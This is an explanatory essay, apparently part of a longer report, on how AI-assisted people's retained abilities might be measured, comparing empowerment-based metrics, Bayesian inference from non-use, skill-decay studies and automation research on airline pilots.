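The scores often tracked ability. On three of the four types of website in a web-browsing benchmark, the rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. The method could also pick out important actions. In one test, an agent had to find a password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration panel. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. (True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign is an artefact of the approximation.)

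This success does not carry over easily to people. The researchers assigned the agents a wide variety of goals, and in the Tower of Hanoi they drew the start and target positions at random. The metric never used these goals, but their variety ensured that the logs contained attempts at many different things. No one assigns the shop owner goals at random, so a log of the owner's actions may not contain such a wide range of attempts.

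Song and colleagues found that effective empowerment fell further below capacity as they added disks to the puzzle and boxes to a grid, and the agents' rewards fell too. Since the agents were trying to reach their targets, the shortfall mostly reflected inability. For the owner who writes letters every day, a similar shortfall could be entirely a matter of habit, and we can't distinguish habit from inability by the number alone.

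One of their experiments comes closer to testing an unused skill. They removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, and effective empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. The underlying model was unchanged, so it still had whatever skills it used when given the instruction, but the score measured only what it did without it.

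Effective empowerment can also overstate how empowered someone is. In a customer-service benchmark with three sizes of the same model, the larger models scored higher on this measure for airline tasks, as expected. On retail tasks, where all three succeeded less than 8 per cent of the time, the smaller models scored higher. They invented a variety of invalid commands, and each command produced its own error message, so an observer could predict a lot about what would happen next from their actions. A person who failed in many different ways, such as a website owner who broke her site differently each afternoon, would also score well.

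Something similar happened in the browsing tests, which used a copy of the discussion site Reddit. One model left the site for outside websites in 40 per cent of its runs, which raised its score but didn't help with its tasks.

### Goal-conditioned policies

Heitzig and Potham do not reward such wandering because they count only goals attained. The credit an unused skill gets then depends on the goal-conditioned policy that someone supplied to the AI system.

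In their examples, Heitzig and Potham use two simple models of human error. One makes better actions exponentially more likely than worse ones. In the other, the person takes the best action except with a small probability ε (epsilon), when they act at random. Applied to the ten-step website repair, the second model shows how much depends on one parameter. If any random step ruins the repair, the chance of success is (1 − ε)^10. With the owner's other three chances unchanged and ζ = 2, the results are:

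| Assumed error rate per step (ε) | Chance of repairing the website | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.58 bits |
| 0.02 | 0.82 | 1.42 bits |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.09 bits |

With her true chance of 0.2, the figure is 1.03 bits. An estimator would probably have to fit ε to her letters, since those are what she has been seen doing. She hardly ever makes a mistake in them, so the fitted error rate would be tiny and the model would credit her with the website as well. A model trained on her recent afternoons, without data on what she was trying to achieve, would err in the opposite direction. It would predict that she writes letters whatever her goal is, and would give her no credit for the other three jobs.

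Heitzig and Potham expect that population statistics could supply much of the list of possible goals, so the system needn't study each person's. This may work for goals, since most shop owners want their accounts to balance, but it is less promising for skills. What most shop owners can do is weak evidence of what one owner can still do after delegating her accounts for three years.

A measure based on goals isn't always more cautious than capacity. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a single choice, individual power is at least as large as capacity if the person is perfectly rational, every final outcome counts as a goal and ζ = 1. This is no longer guaranteed once the model allows for human error. Avoiding overcrediting therefore requires an accurate model of the person, which the formula doesn't provide.

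### How the measures bound one another

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect these approaches in a chain of inequalities. The link is what they call goal revelation, which is how much an observer who watched events unfold would learn about the goal the person was pursuing. In words, the chain is

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ capacity.

Realised influence is the information that flows from the person's actual actions to later states. It is similar to effective empowerment but defined slightly differently, as directed information. At each step, this measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next state, given the earlier states. The difference matters because people react to what they see, as the owner does when she spots an error in the accounts and goes back to fix it.

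**From attainment to revelation.** Suppose an observer sees which job got done and guesses that it was the owner's goal. If the owner often succeeds, the observer is often right. The observer's chance of being right is at least the owner's average capability, which is at least 2^I / N, where I is the owner's individual power and N is the number of goals. Fano's inequality converts that chance into a minimum number of bits. This step requires that all goals are equally likely, that no sequence of events satisfies two of them, and that none is guaranteed from the start.

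**From revelation to realised influence.** Her goal can affect the shop only through her actions, so events can't reveal more about the goal than her actions contribute to them. They may reveal less, because some of her influence may be unrelated to her goal. If she tosses a coin to choose between white and cream paper for her letters, her choice affects the world but reveals nothing about what she wanted.

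**From realised influence to capacity.** Capacity is the maximum influence across every way of acting, including the owner's actual one, so it can't be smaller than realised influence. This holds only if both figures use the same probabilities of what follows each action. If an estimator takes one figure from a log and the other from a simulator, capacity can come out smaller.

When the owner has today's skills and her goals are equally frequent, the floor is 0.22 bits, revelation and realised influence are both 1.52 bits, and capacity is 1.55 bits. Revelation and realised influence are equal here because her goal determines which job she attempts.

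If she writes letters on 90 per cent of afternoons because that is usually what she wants to do, her goals are no longer equally likely, so the floor does not apply. Revelation and realised influence drop to 0.56 bits, while capacity stays at 1.55 bits.

The difference between capacity and realised influence is now 0.99 bits, which in this example is nearly equal to the amount of unused skill. She would regain about 0.96 bits by doing each job equally often, and the remaining 0.03 come from the peculiar mix of attempts that maximises information. But the example uses her true chances of success and a list of actions that contains only four useful jobs.

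Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the term "capacity margin" for the difference between the influence an environment offers a person and the influence the person uses. They state that this margin is "not a deficiency of the human's behaviour". Someone who chooses among N goals needs at most log2 N bits of influence, even if the environment offers more.

In the toggle board example, a person has three turns and starts in a hub connected to four rooms. The person has four possible goals, one for each room. There is also a board with seven switches. A robot decides whether the doors or the switches respond to the person.

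If the switches respond, the person can flip one of the seven or do nothing on each of the three turns. This gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits of capacity, but the doors don't open, so every goal has a capability of 0. If the doors respond instead, the person can enter any of the four rooms on any of the three turns, or stay in the hub throughout. This gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits of capacity, but every goal is attainable with certainty.

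When the switches are live, a person who keeps trying to enter a room has no realised influence. Anyone who read the margin as unused skill would credit them with 9 bits of dormant ability, even though they can't get anything they might want.

Goal revelation can mislead as well. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider a person who has two goals and achieves whichever one they pursue 90 per cent of the time, which gives a revelation of 0.9 bits. If somebody rewires the controls so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, revelation is still 0.9 bits for an observer who knows about the rewiring, but the person's chance of getting what they want falls from 0.9 to 0.

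The three kinds of score also disagree in ordinary cases. The researchers generated 50,000 random one-step situations, in groups of 50, with no irrelevant switches or rewired controls. The chain held in every situation, but the same situation scored highest on both capacity and revelation in only 57.8 per cent of groups, and on both revelation and the attainment floor in 41.8 per cent.

### What a log can supply

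The attainment floor depends on the person's capability for each goal, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a log can't provide this. They therefore derive a second lower bound on goal revelation, the satisfaction floor, from two figures that a log can contain.

The first figure, P, is how often the person achieves the goal they are pursuing. The second, K, is the average number of goals that come true in each period, whether or not the person was pursuing them. If there are N possible goals, K/N is the chance that a goal picked at random would come true anyway. The bound is

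goal revelation ≥ P log2 [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log2 [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)].

The right-hand side measures how far the success rate under pursuit is from the success rate by chance, and is zero when the two are equal. Unlike the attainment floor, this bound also holds when several goals can be met at the same time.

To compute it, an observer needs to divide the log into periods, record which goals came true in each, and know which goal the person was pursuing. The goal being pursued is the hardest to find out, because a log of completed jobs doesn't contain it. The result also depends on the list of goals and the length of the periods.

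Suppose the owner pursues her four goals equally often and, with the assistant switched off, succeeds 65 per cent of the time. No job gets done unless she is working on it, so P and K are both 0.65. The floor is 0.86 bits, below the true revelation of 1.52. If the assistant is on and finishes all four jobs every day whatever she wants, P is 1, K is 4 and the floor is 0. A floor of 0 fairly describes her influence over the shop, but her skills are the same in both cases.

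The bound is meant to be cautious, but it assumes that all goals are equally likely, which can be badly wrong for someone who delegates. In a log where the owner wants to write letters every day, always succeeds, and nothing else gets done, P = 1 and K = 1. An estimator who still enters N = 4 gets a floor of log2 4 = 2 bits, the highest possible value, on the basis of one skill. The true revelation is zero because the owner's goal never varies.

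Calculating her success rate for each goal separately and weighting the goals equally would fix this. But that requires periods when she pursued the accounts, the tax return and the website, and her log has none.

Two shop owners might both have written letters every afternoon for three years, with the same results. If they tried using their websites, one would succeed 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent. Their logs are identical, so any calculation that uses only the logs must give them the same score. Telling them apart requires other information, such as older records, other people's results or a test.

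The table lists what each measure needs and how it goes wrong when a skill is out of use.

| Measure | Data needed | Treatment of an unused skill | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | The probability of each later state after every possible action | Full credit if some listed sequence of actions would produce the result | Too high if actions are elementary moves such as keystrokes; too low if the list comes from recent behaviour |
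| Spread of random rollouts | A simulator | Credit only if random actions would stumble on the result | Too high for easy moves the person can't make; too low for skilled work |
| Effective empowerment | A log of actions and later states | No credit | Usually too low; too high if mistakes have varied results |
| Individual power | A list of goals and a goal-conditioned policy | Whatever credit the model of the person implies | Either way, depending on the model |
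| Satisfaction floor | A log showing the goal pursued and the goals that came true in each period | No credit unless the person sometimes pursues that goal | Low by design; far too high if the goals pursued are few and the formula treats them as evenly spread |

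## What non-use does and does not show about ability

Different histories can produce the same log. The shop owner has not done her accounts for three years. She may have forgotten how, stopped caring whether they balance, or found that using the assistant is less work. She may also still be able to do them but believe that she can't. She has not repaired her website either, perhaps for one of the same reasons, or perhaps because it has never broken.

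People probably often leave a skill unused because the assistant is convenient. *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action* cites earlier findings that people with several ways of reaching a goal tend to choose the least effortful, and that they prefer to offload mentally demanding tasks. Pairs of people choose the route with the least total effort even when it means more work for one of them. An assistant that does the accounts in seconds will therefore attract both people who can do them and people who can't.

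### How ability, reward and effort combine

Suppose the shop starts selling abroad, and the owner has to decide whether to fill in a customs form herself. If she spends t hours on it, the chance that the form is correct is 1 − e^(−αt), where α (alpha) is her ability. A correct form is worth μ (mu) pounds to her, and each hour costs her k pounds in lost time and tedium. She also has an assistant that puts right a wrong or missing form with probability q, so her own work only matters in the remaining cases. She chooses t to maximise

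(1 − q) μ (1 − e^(−αt)) − kt.

Her first few minutes of work bring in α(1 − q)μ pounds per hour, and the return falls after that. She therefore never starts if

α (1 − q) μ ≤ k.

If she doesn't fill in the form, an observer learns that the left side is no larger than the right, but not the value of any of the four quantities. The observer doesn't even learn about her true α, because her decision depends on the ability she thinks she has.

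In the first row of the table, a correct form is worth £100, an hour costs her £20, α is 2 and there is no assistant. She works for 1.15 hours and gets the form right 90 per cent of the time. Each later row changes one thing.

| What has changed | Initial return on her time (£ per hour) | Does she fill in the form? | Chance of a correct form if she spent an hour on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | Yes | 86% |
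| She has lost the skill and knows it (α = 0.1) | 10 | No | 10% |
| She no longer cares much (μ = £5) | 10 | No | 86% |
| The assistant fixes 95% of wrong or missing forms | 10 | No | 86% |
| She wrongly believes that her α is 0.1 | 10 | No | 86% |
| She has no parcels to send abroad | 0 | No | 86% |

The records are identical in the last five rows, but she has lost skill in only one of them. A higher cost of effort would also produce this record. If she were so busy that an hour cost her £250, she would not fill in the form even with her skill intact and no assistant.

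An observer can learn more about the ability of someone who does fill in forms. Suppose a second person has an α of 5 but values a correct form at only £40. This person and the owner in the first row both get 90 per cent of their forms right, so anyone looking only at results would rank them equal. But the second person spends only 0.46 hours on each form. The observer can calculate ability from the success rate p and the hours spent per form t, using α = −ln(1 − p)/t, which gives 2 for the owner and 5 for the second person.

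Alekseev (2019), in *Using response times to measure ability on a cognitive task*, applies the same principle to a laboratory test in which people match digits to symbols. His model separates ability from motivation, and he estimates both from people's answers and their response times, which he uses as a proxy for effort. He found that scores were a noisy and biased measure of ability, and that ranking people by score misranked their ability in a substantial number of cases.

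Like counting outcomes in a log, this method gives 0/0 for a skill that is out of use.

Watching the owner in more situations would help, because an outage sets q to 0 and a large order raises μ. However, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't remove the ambiguity. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores each action by how much the person wants it, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner does much the same job as a goal-conditioned policy. Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation can fit any reward function to that behaviour by choosing a planner that produces it whatever the reward.

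Under that planner, the shop owner writes letters no matter what she wants, so her C for the accounts is 0. A different planner always takes the action with the greatest immediate reward. It fits her log equally well if writing letters is what she wants, but under it she would attempt the accounts as soon as she wanted them. A third explanation is that she wants the opposite of everything she does and always makes the worst choice.

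Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these odd pairs of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. They argue that such pairs are among the simplest, and that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex. Their argument requires a "reasonable" programming language, and what counts as one is an open problem. An observer therefore has to assume something about what people want or how they plan.

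A mild assumption about what someone wants can be enough to make non-use informative. If we assume that a shop owner wants to avoid a fine, then missing the tax deadline during an outage is evidence that she lacks either the skill or the confidence. The theorem also doesn't rule out counting results. If she attempts the accounts ten times and they balance eight times, that record is a fact about her regardless of what she wanted, though she might have done better with more effort.

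### How far non-use should lower a belief

Suppose an estimator begins with a belief of 0.8 that the owner has retained a skill, and then learns that she hasn't used it. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(no use | skill retained) / P(no use | skill lost).

A belief of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. We assume for now that someone who has lost the skill is never seen using it, so the probability of seeing no use if the skill is lost, which is the denominator of the fraction, is 1.

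Non-use is strong evidence of lost skill only when a skilled person would probably have used the skill. With an assistant at hand, a skilled person would have a 95 per cent chance of not using it, so non-use lowers the odds that the person still has the skill from 4 to 3.8, a probability of about 0.79. If there is no assistant and the need comes up often, that chance is only 10 per cent, and non-use lowers the odds from 4 to 0.4, a probability of about 0.29.

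The figure of 0.79 is not good grounds for believing that the skill survives, because nearly all of it comes from the estimator's starting figure of 0.8. With a starting figure of 0.3, the same record would have given 0.29. If she stopped only because of the assistant, the record is weak evidence either way. The estimator still needs a reason for the starting figure, such as evidence about how long similar skills last.

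Long periods of non-use are easy to overcount. The owner has gone 36 months without doing her accounts. If each month were a separate piece of evidence, the chance of a skilled person showing no use throughout would be 0.95^36, or 0.16, and the belief would fall to 0.39. But she made one decision to hand the accounts over and may never have reconsidered it. In that case the three years count as a single observation, and the belief stays at 0.79. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, as people do reconsider now and then, for example when the price of the assistant goes up. (Three years also give the skill time to fade, but that belongs in the starting figure.)

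The estimate also depends on whether "no use" means no successes or no attempts. If the log records every attempt, people who have lost the skill will sometimes appear in it for failed attempts. Suppose that without an assistant they would make no attempt 60 per cent of the time. The odds that a person with no recorded attempts still has the skill are then 4 × 0.1/0.6, or 0.67, which makes the belief that they have it 0.40 instead of 0.29.

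The 95 per cent figure applies to someone who already has the assistant running. When people choose whether to get one, their choice may also be evidence about their ability. If 60 per cent of owners who could do their accounts took up the assistant, and all of those who couldn't, then learning that an owner had taken it up would lower the belief that they could do their accounts from 0.8 to 0.71. If the assistant arrived in a software update that nobody chose, having it would not lower that belief.

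### Inferring ability and effort together

People often judge one another's abilities from incomplete records, and psychologists have modelled how they do it. *Collaborative decision making is grounded in representations of other people's competence* (Xiang, Vélez and Gershman, 2023) proposes a belief–desire–competence framework, in which people reason about how much effort they and their partners will make, given the rewards at stake and how competent each of them is. Three experiments tested the framework by having a total of 249 participants predict whether joint efforts would succeed, choose incentives for collaborators and choose whom to recruit.

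Zimmerman (2025), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Xiang, Vélez & Gershman (2023, JEP:G)*, repeated that experiment with 50 new participants, who watched pairs of fictional contestants try to lift a box. Each contestant tried alone for $10, then alone for $20, and then the two tried together for $20 each. The participants rated the contestants' strength from 1 to 10 after every round. They also rated effort after each successful lift and estimated the chance of success before the second and third rounds. They knew the box always weighed the same and took 5 points of strength to lift, so an average contestant, with a strength of 5, would need full effort and one with a strength of 10 would need only half.

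These fixed quantities make it possible to tell weakness from lack of effort. Suppose a contestant fails for $10 and then lifts the box for $20. Neither the box nor the contestant's strength has changed, so the larger reward must have led to more effort. The contestant's strength is at least about 5, and anyone who judged it by the first round alone would have underestimated it. A contestant who fails both times might be weak, or might be strong but unwilling to exert themselves for $20.

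Participants seemed to reason this way. In the replication, when both contestants had failed twice alone, participants still gave the pair a 43 per cent chance of lifting the box together (95 per cent confidence interval 34 to 53). The standardised effect size was 1.31, compared with 1.47 in the original study. The 43 per cent estimate makes sense because two contestants with a strength of 4 would each fail alone but, if their forces add up, could succeed together at about 63 per cent effort.

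The estimated chance of joint success generally rose with the number of solo successes. Zimmerman's *Thinking About Collaborators* (2025) describes two simpler models that Xiang and colleagues compared with their own. In one, contestants decide how hard to try as if they were working alone. In the other, they expect their partner to make a full effort and add only what is missing. Only Xiang and colleagues' own model, in which each contestant anticipates the other's effort, predicted both answers like the 43 per cent one and the general rise.

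The results are good evidence of how people reason about ability, but not of how often they are right, because the contestants were fictional and had no true strength against which to check the participants' ratings. Unlike anyone judging the shop owner, the participants knew the weight and the reward, and could assume that strength stayed constant over three rounds and that contestants would try harder for more money. The owner's skill may have changed over three years, and nobody knows what balanced accounts are worth to her. Most importantly, every contestant attempted every lift, so the participants never had to interpret a decision not to try.

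### Inferring ability from the demands of other tasks

A skill that never appears in the record may share components with skills that do. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris et al., 2023) uses this overlap to infer several abilities of a single subject at once. Its subjects were AI agents that searched for a reward in a simulated three-dimensional arena. An agent that fails to fetch a reward from behind a wall may have forgotten where the reward was, or be bad at getting around walls. If it does well on other tasks that require memory or navigation, it probably lacks object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist.

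To infer an agent's abilities, the researchers first describe what each task demands, such as the reward's size and distance. For each ability, they subtract the demand from the agent's level and use an S-shaped curve to convert the difference into a chance of meeting that demand. They multiply these chances when the agent needs all of the abilities, since good navigation is no use to an agent that can't see the reward. They then work backwards from the agent's successes and failures to its most plausible ability levels.

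They first applied the method to 68 entrants in a competition, using 69 tasks. For agents that succeeded between 20 and 70 per cent of the time, it predicted results on unseen tasks better than the agent's overall success rate did. The ability estimates were quite uncertain, though. For one agent with a 54 per cent success rate, the estimate of navigation ability was 2.5 on a scale up to 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.08.

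The competition entrants' true abilities were unknown, so the researchers simulated 30 agents whose abilities they chose. One team designed the agents, and a second team, which didn't know the design, tried to infer the agents' abilities from test results. The second team described about 75 per cent of the agents correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error ranged from 0.15 for memory to 0.38 for handling ramps. For object permanence, it was 0.28 across all 30 agents but 0.13 for the 13 whose behaviour depended only on features in the model.

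The method made mistakes in both directions. It failed to detect some agents that had no object permanence but imitated it by going to the last place they had seen the reward. Another agent had robust object permanence, but only in tasks with cups. The model had no variable for the type of task, so it wrongly counted the agent's failures in other tasks as evidence that the agent lacked object permanence.

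Suppose the shop owner must read the form properly, get the arithmetic right and know this year's rules to file a correct tax return. If her chances of these are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7, and are independent, her chance of filing a correct return is about 0.60. Her letters to suppliers contain prices and discounts, so they might give good evidence of the first two figures, but they contain nothing about tax rules. An estimator who had only the letters could conclude that her chance of filing a correct return is at most 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, but could not say how far below that it is.

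Inferring ability from task performance requires tasks with varied, well-understood demands, and it assumes that each ability stays fixed while the evidence is collected. It also works best when the subject is trying. Burden and colleagues' method can represent certain preferences, such as a tendency to turn left, but an agent that had lost interest in the reward would look much like one that had lost its abilities.

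Difficulty matters even when there is only one ability to infer. Mercier, de Lanerolle and colleagues, in *Inferring Arithmetic Skill from Speed and Accuracy*, told 224 participants whether a virtual person had solved one arithmetic problem within 30 seconds, and asked them to predict that person's success on 14 others. In the model the researchers tested,

P(success) = Φ((θ − β)/ε),

where θ (theta) is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the problem, ε sets how much luck matters, and Φ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. Success on a hard problem raises the estimate of θ more than success on an easy one. This model explained 89 per cent of the variation in participants' average predictions, against 39 and 59 per cent for two rules of thumb. The predictions also tracked how people who solved or failed one problem really did on the others.

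So it may be worth asking the owner's colleagues what she can do, if they have seen her do something difficult. But they may overlook how long it took her. In a second study with 354 participants, Mercier and colleagues varied the time limit. Solving a problem within 20 seconds should be better evidence of skill than solving it within 40, but participants did not appear to take this into account. People do notice time when they judge effort. In *Perceiving others' cognitive effort through movement*, Székely and Michael (2023) had participants watch an agent deciphering a captcha, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. Over two experiments with 462 participants, people consistently rated the effort higher when the agent took longer, but the length and speed of the agent's movements had no consistent effect.

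### When behaviour makes people look too capable

Estimates of ability based on behaviour are too low when people don't attempt things they could do, or attempt them half-heartedly. They are too high when a person's recorded successes came from something other than their ability, or from an ability they have since lost.

Help from an assistant is the most obvious example. Suppose an estimator thinks a person is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled at preparing tax returns, then finds a correct return in her files. Skilled people working alone get it right 90 per cent of the time, and unskilled people 10 per cent. If the estimator knows she worked alone, the estimated probability that she is skilled rises from 0.50 to 0.90. Now suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that an assistant prepared the return, whether or not she is skilled, and that the assistant is right 98 per cent of the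 time. A skilled person would then have a correct return 97.2 per cent of the time and an unskilled person 89.2 per cent, so the estimated probability rises only to 0.52.

Mercier and colleagues told participants to do the arithmetic in their heads and added an extra question designed to detect outside tools. In the first study, they excluded 35 of 300 people, more than a tenth, on suspicion of using calculation aids. In the second, they excluded 25 of 400 for answering the extra question correctly and 18 for reporting that they had used an aid. Although those participants were told not to use help, the shop owner's software encourages her to use it, and a log of finished documents may not show which work is hers and which is the assistant's.

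A model that ignores changes over time can give old successes too much weight. The formula above treats the skill θ as constant, which is reasonable for a quiz that lasts a few minutes. Fitted to the owner's whole record, however, the same model would count a tax return from three years ago as much as one from last week. Suppose that a fifth of people with the skill lost it in each year of disuse. If the owner had a 0.95 probability of having the skill three years ago and hasn't used it since, that probability should now be 0.95 × 0.8³, or about 0.49.

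People also choose which tasks to keep doing themselves. Suppose the owner's chance of balancing the accounts is 0.95 in nine ordinary months of the year and 0.35 in the three months around Christmas and the sales. Her average over the year is 0.80. If she did the accounts herself in the ordinary months and gave the assistant the others, her recorded success rate would be 0.95. That estimate would be too high for the year as a whole, even though all the successes were recent and her own.

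### Signs of each cause

Besides the number of finished jobs, logs often show when the change happened, how the last few attempts turned out and what happened during outages. These details can make one explanation more likely than another. The table lists signs to look for and reasons to be careful about each.

| Explanation | Signs in the data | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | The last attempts took longer or contained more mistakes; she now accepts errors from the assistant that she used to correct; deadlines pass during outages | Tiredness or a lack of interest can also slow people down |
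| Changed goals | Nobody does the job any more, including the assistant; she doesn't open the results when they arrive | An assistant may keep producing something that she no longer wants |
| Cheaper route | The job still gets done; she stopped when the assistant arrived, with no earlier decline; she takes the job back during outages or price rises | The skill may have faded since she stopped |
| Low confidence | She starts and gives up before she could know the result; her abandoned drafts turn out to be correct; she asks for checks on work that needs no changes | People who are right about their lack of skill also give up early |
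| No occasion | Nothing happened that called for the skill, and nobody else used it either | She may be avoiding situations that would call for it |
| Success was not her own | Text appears in large blocks; finishing times are implausibly short; quality falls during outages | She may have prepared the work elsewhere and pasted it in |
| Success is out of date | The last unaided success was long ago; the software or rules have changed since | Related work may have kept the skill in use |

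Outages are particularly informative because they remove the easier route and change little else. If the owner does her accounts while the assistant is down, the estimator has a recent attempt to count. If she doesn't, how much this shows about her ability depends on whether she could wait. Someone who expects the assistant back in an hour has no reason to do the job herself, however skilled she is. An outage that lasts through a tax deadline is close to the case in which a skilled person would show no use only 10 per cent of the time.

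Several explanations can be true at once, and one can lead to another. The owner may have handed over the website because the assistant was quicker, forgotten how to repair it through lack of practice, and then lost her confidence after a failed attempt. An estimator could correctly infer from the date she stopped that she had found a quicker option, but her chance of repairing the website today is 0.2. She stopped doing the accounts on the same date and for the same reason, and her chance of doing them today is 0.8. If the log contains no outages or other recent attempts, an estimator can arrange a test or, if that isn't possible, report a range that allows for the missing attempts.

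## How long unused skills last

A log can show that the shop owner stopped doing her accounts three years ago, but not how much of the skill she still has. To judge that, an estimator needs to know how well other people have kept skills they stopped using. Psychologists have studied this for more than a century, and recent studies have tested people who had been working with AI.

When people do worse without help, they may have lost a skill, be trying less hard, or never have learned the task. Someone who is trying less hard still has the skill, so their latent capability has not changed. Someone who has lost the skill may be able to regain it with practice. Someone who never learned the task has no skill to count, even if their records contain a lot of finished work.

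### What people lose when they stop practising

In a typical experiment, researchers train people to a set standard, test them, and test them again after a period without practice. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results of this kind from just over 50 articles. They expressed each change as an effect size,

d = (average score after the break − average score at the end of training) / standard deviation,

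where the standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. Right after training, d was −0.01. After more than 365 days without use it was −1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after such a break does worse than about 92 per cent of people who have just finished training.

A loss of 1.4 standard deviations is large, but its effect on the chance of success depends on how demanding the task is. Suppose everyone's score drops by that much. If 99 per cent of trainees could do a task at the end of training, 82 per cent could still do it after the break. If 90 per cent could do it at first, only 45 per cent still could. People whose skill far exceeds what a task demands can lose a lot of it and still succeed.

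This may partly explain why overlearning protects skills. Overlearning means continuing to train after reaching the standard, such as doing 15 practice runs when ten were enough to get one right. According to Arthur and colleagues, it appears to be the most important influence on how well people retain a skill. Suppose the shop owner kept her accounts every week for years but repaired the website only a few times. Even if she was equally reliable at both three years ago, an estimator should expect her bookkeeping skills to have lasted better.

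The type of task also matters. Arthur and colleagues found that physical skills faded less than mental ones, and that skills from ordinary life or work, such as typing or flying, faded less than skills learned for artificial laboratory tasks. People also lost less skill on tasks scored by speed than on tasks scored by accuracy. Earlier experiments had found that people forget fixed sequences with a definite end, such as preflight checks, faster than continuous activities such as steering.

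Some psychologists had expected mental skills to last longer because people can rehearse them in their heads. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which people rehearsed during the break, so their comparison covers only skills that were completely out of use. An owner who reads the assistant's accounts every month may get some of this rehearsal.

How much people seem to have lost depends partly on the test. The loss was smaller when people only had to recognise the right answer, and when the second test matched the conditions of the first. The owner might therefore do better if her accounting software lists the expense categories than if she has to remember them or the layout has changed.

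These averages are a weak basis for judging one shop owner. Laboratory studies supplied 88 per cent of the data, and people who learn a task for an experiment have rarely practised it for years. The studies with long breaks may also have used different tasks from those with short ones, so the fall from −0.01 to −1.4 doesn't show how quickly any one skill fades. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, notes that earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, mostly with short breaks. It treats the length of the break as a continuous variable, which is more useful for judging old evidence of a skill than a few broad bands. But it covers skills with a physical component, so it is a poor guide to skills such as preparing tax returns.

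### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots are closer to the shop owner's situation, because they trained thoroughly and then handed much of the work to machines. For comparison, an earlier study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls had lasted well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and doing mental calculations.

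Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who never stop flying. They tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had about 17,800 hours of experience on average, including 623 hours in the past year. All 16 had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two still practised, even occasionally, with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (A flight director calculates the control movements that the pilot should make.)

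The researchers had the pilots fly an arrival with full automation and again by hand using only the basic instruments. The table shows how often they avoided a significant error.

| Assignment during arrival | Full automation | By hand, basic instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on course | 100% | 98% |
| Keeping to the assigned speed | 92% | 85% |
| Keeping to the assigned altitude | 98% | 90% |

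The differences were not statistically significant, though a sample of 16 pilots could easily miss a modest decline.

The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, a skill none of them still practised. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. On each of the eight navigation tasks, at least nine pilots succeeded, but only one pilot completed the whole flight without an error. As with the parts of the owner's tax return, the chance of getting everything right was much lower than the chance of getting any one task right.

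The researchers also secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. Nearly all the pilots noticed something was wrong. But when the heading indicator drifted, only 63 per cent checked it against another instrument and 56 per cent diagnosed the fault. Pilots who said they sometimes practised for such failures did no better, possibly because their training covered only a few familiar ones.

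Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation, so none of this proves that the pilots had lost a skill. Some may never have been good at diagnosing faults. The results are still a good guide to what the pilots can do now when a copilot carries out routine tasks but gives no advice.

During the study's flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the automation is doing may keep their mental skills better than those who leave it to run. The correlation can't establish this, because less able pilots might also be the ones whose minds wander more.

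Aviation regulators already treat these skills differently. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but only six months and still be allowed to fly on instruments. An estimator could similarly set expiry dates for old records, with earlier dates for mental procedures.

### How quickly people relearn

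A low score after a long break doesn't show how quickly a skill would return. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then timed himself learning them again. It took him less time than before, even when he could no longer recite a list. The usual measure of this effect is savings:

savings = 1 − (time to relearn / time to learn at first).

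If the owner needed ten weekends to learn to repair her website and would now need one to relearn it, her savings are 90 per cent. Her neighbour, who has never repaired a website, might have the same 0.2 chance of success today but would need all ten weekends to learn. Their retained scores would be the same, but the owner has far more recoverable capability.

Savings in relearning are hard to estimate outside a laboratory because hardly anyone records how long they took to learn something. The effect sizes that Arthur and colleagues collected compare scores on two tests and don't measure the practice needed to close the gap. Armed forces that train reservists once or twice a year expect them to need little refresher training when called up, but this is a planning assumption that would need to be checked for each skill.

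### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

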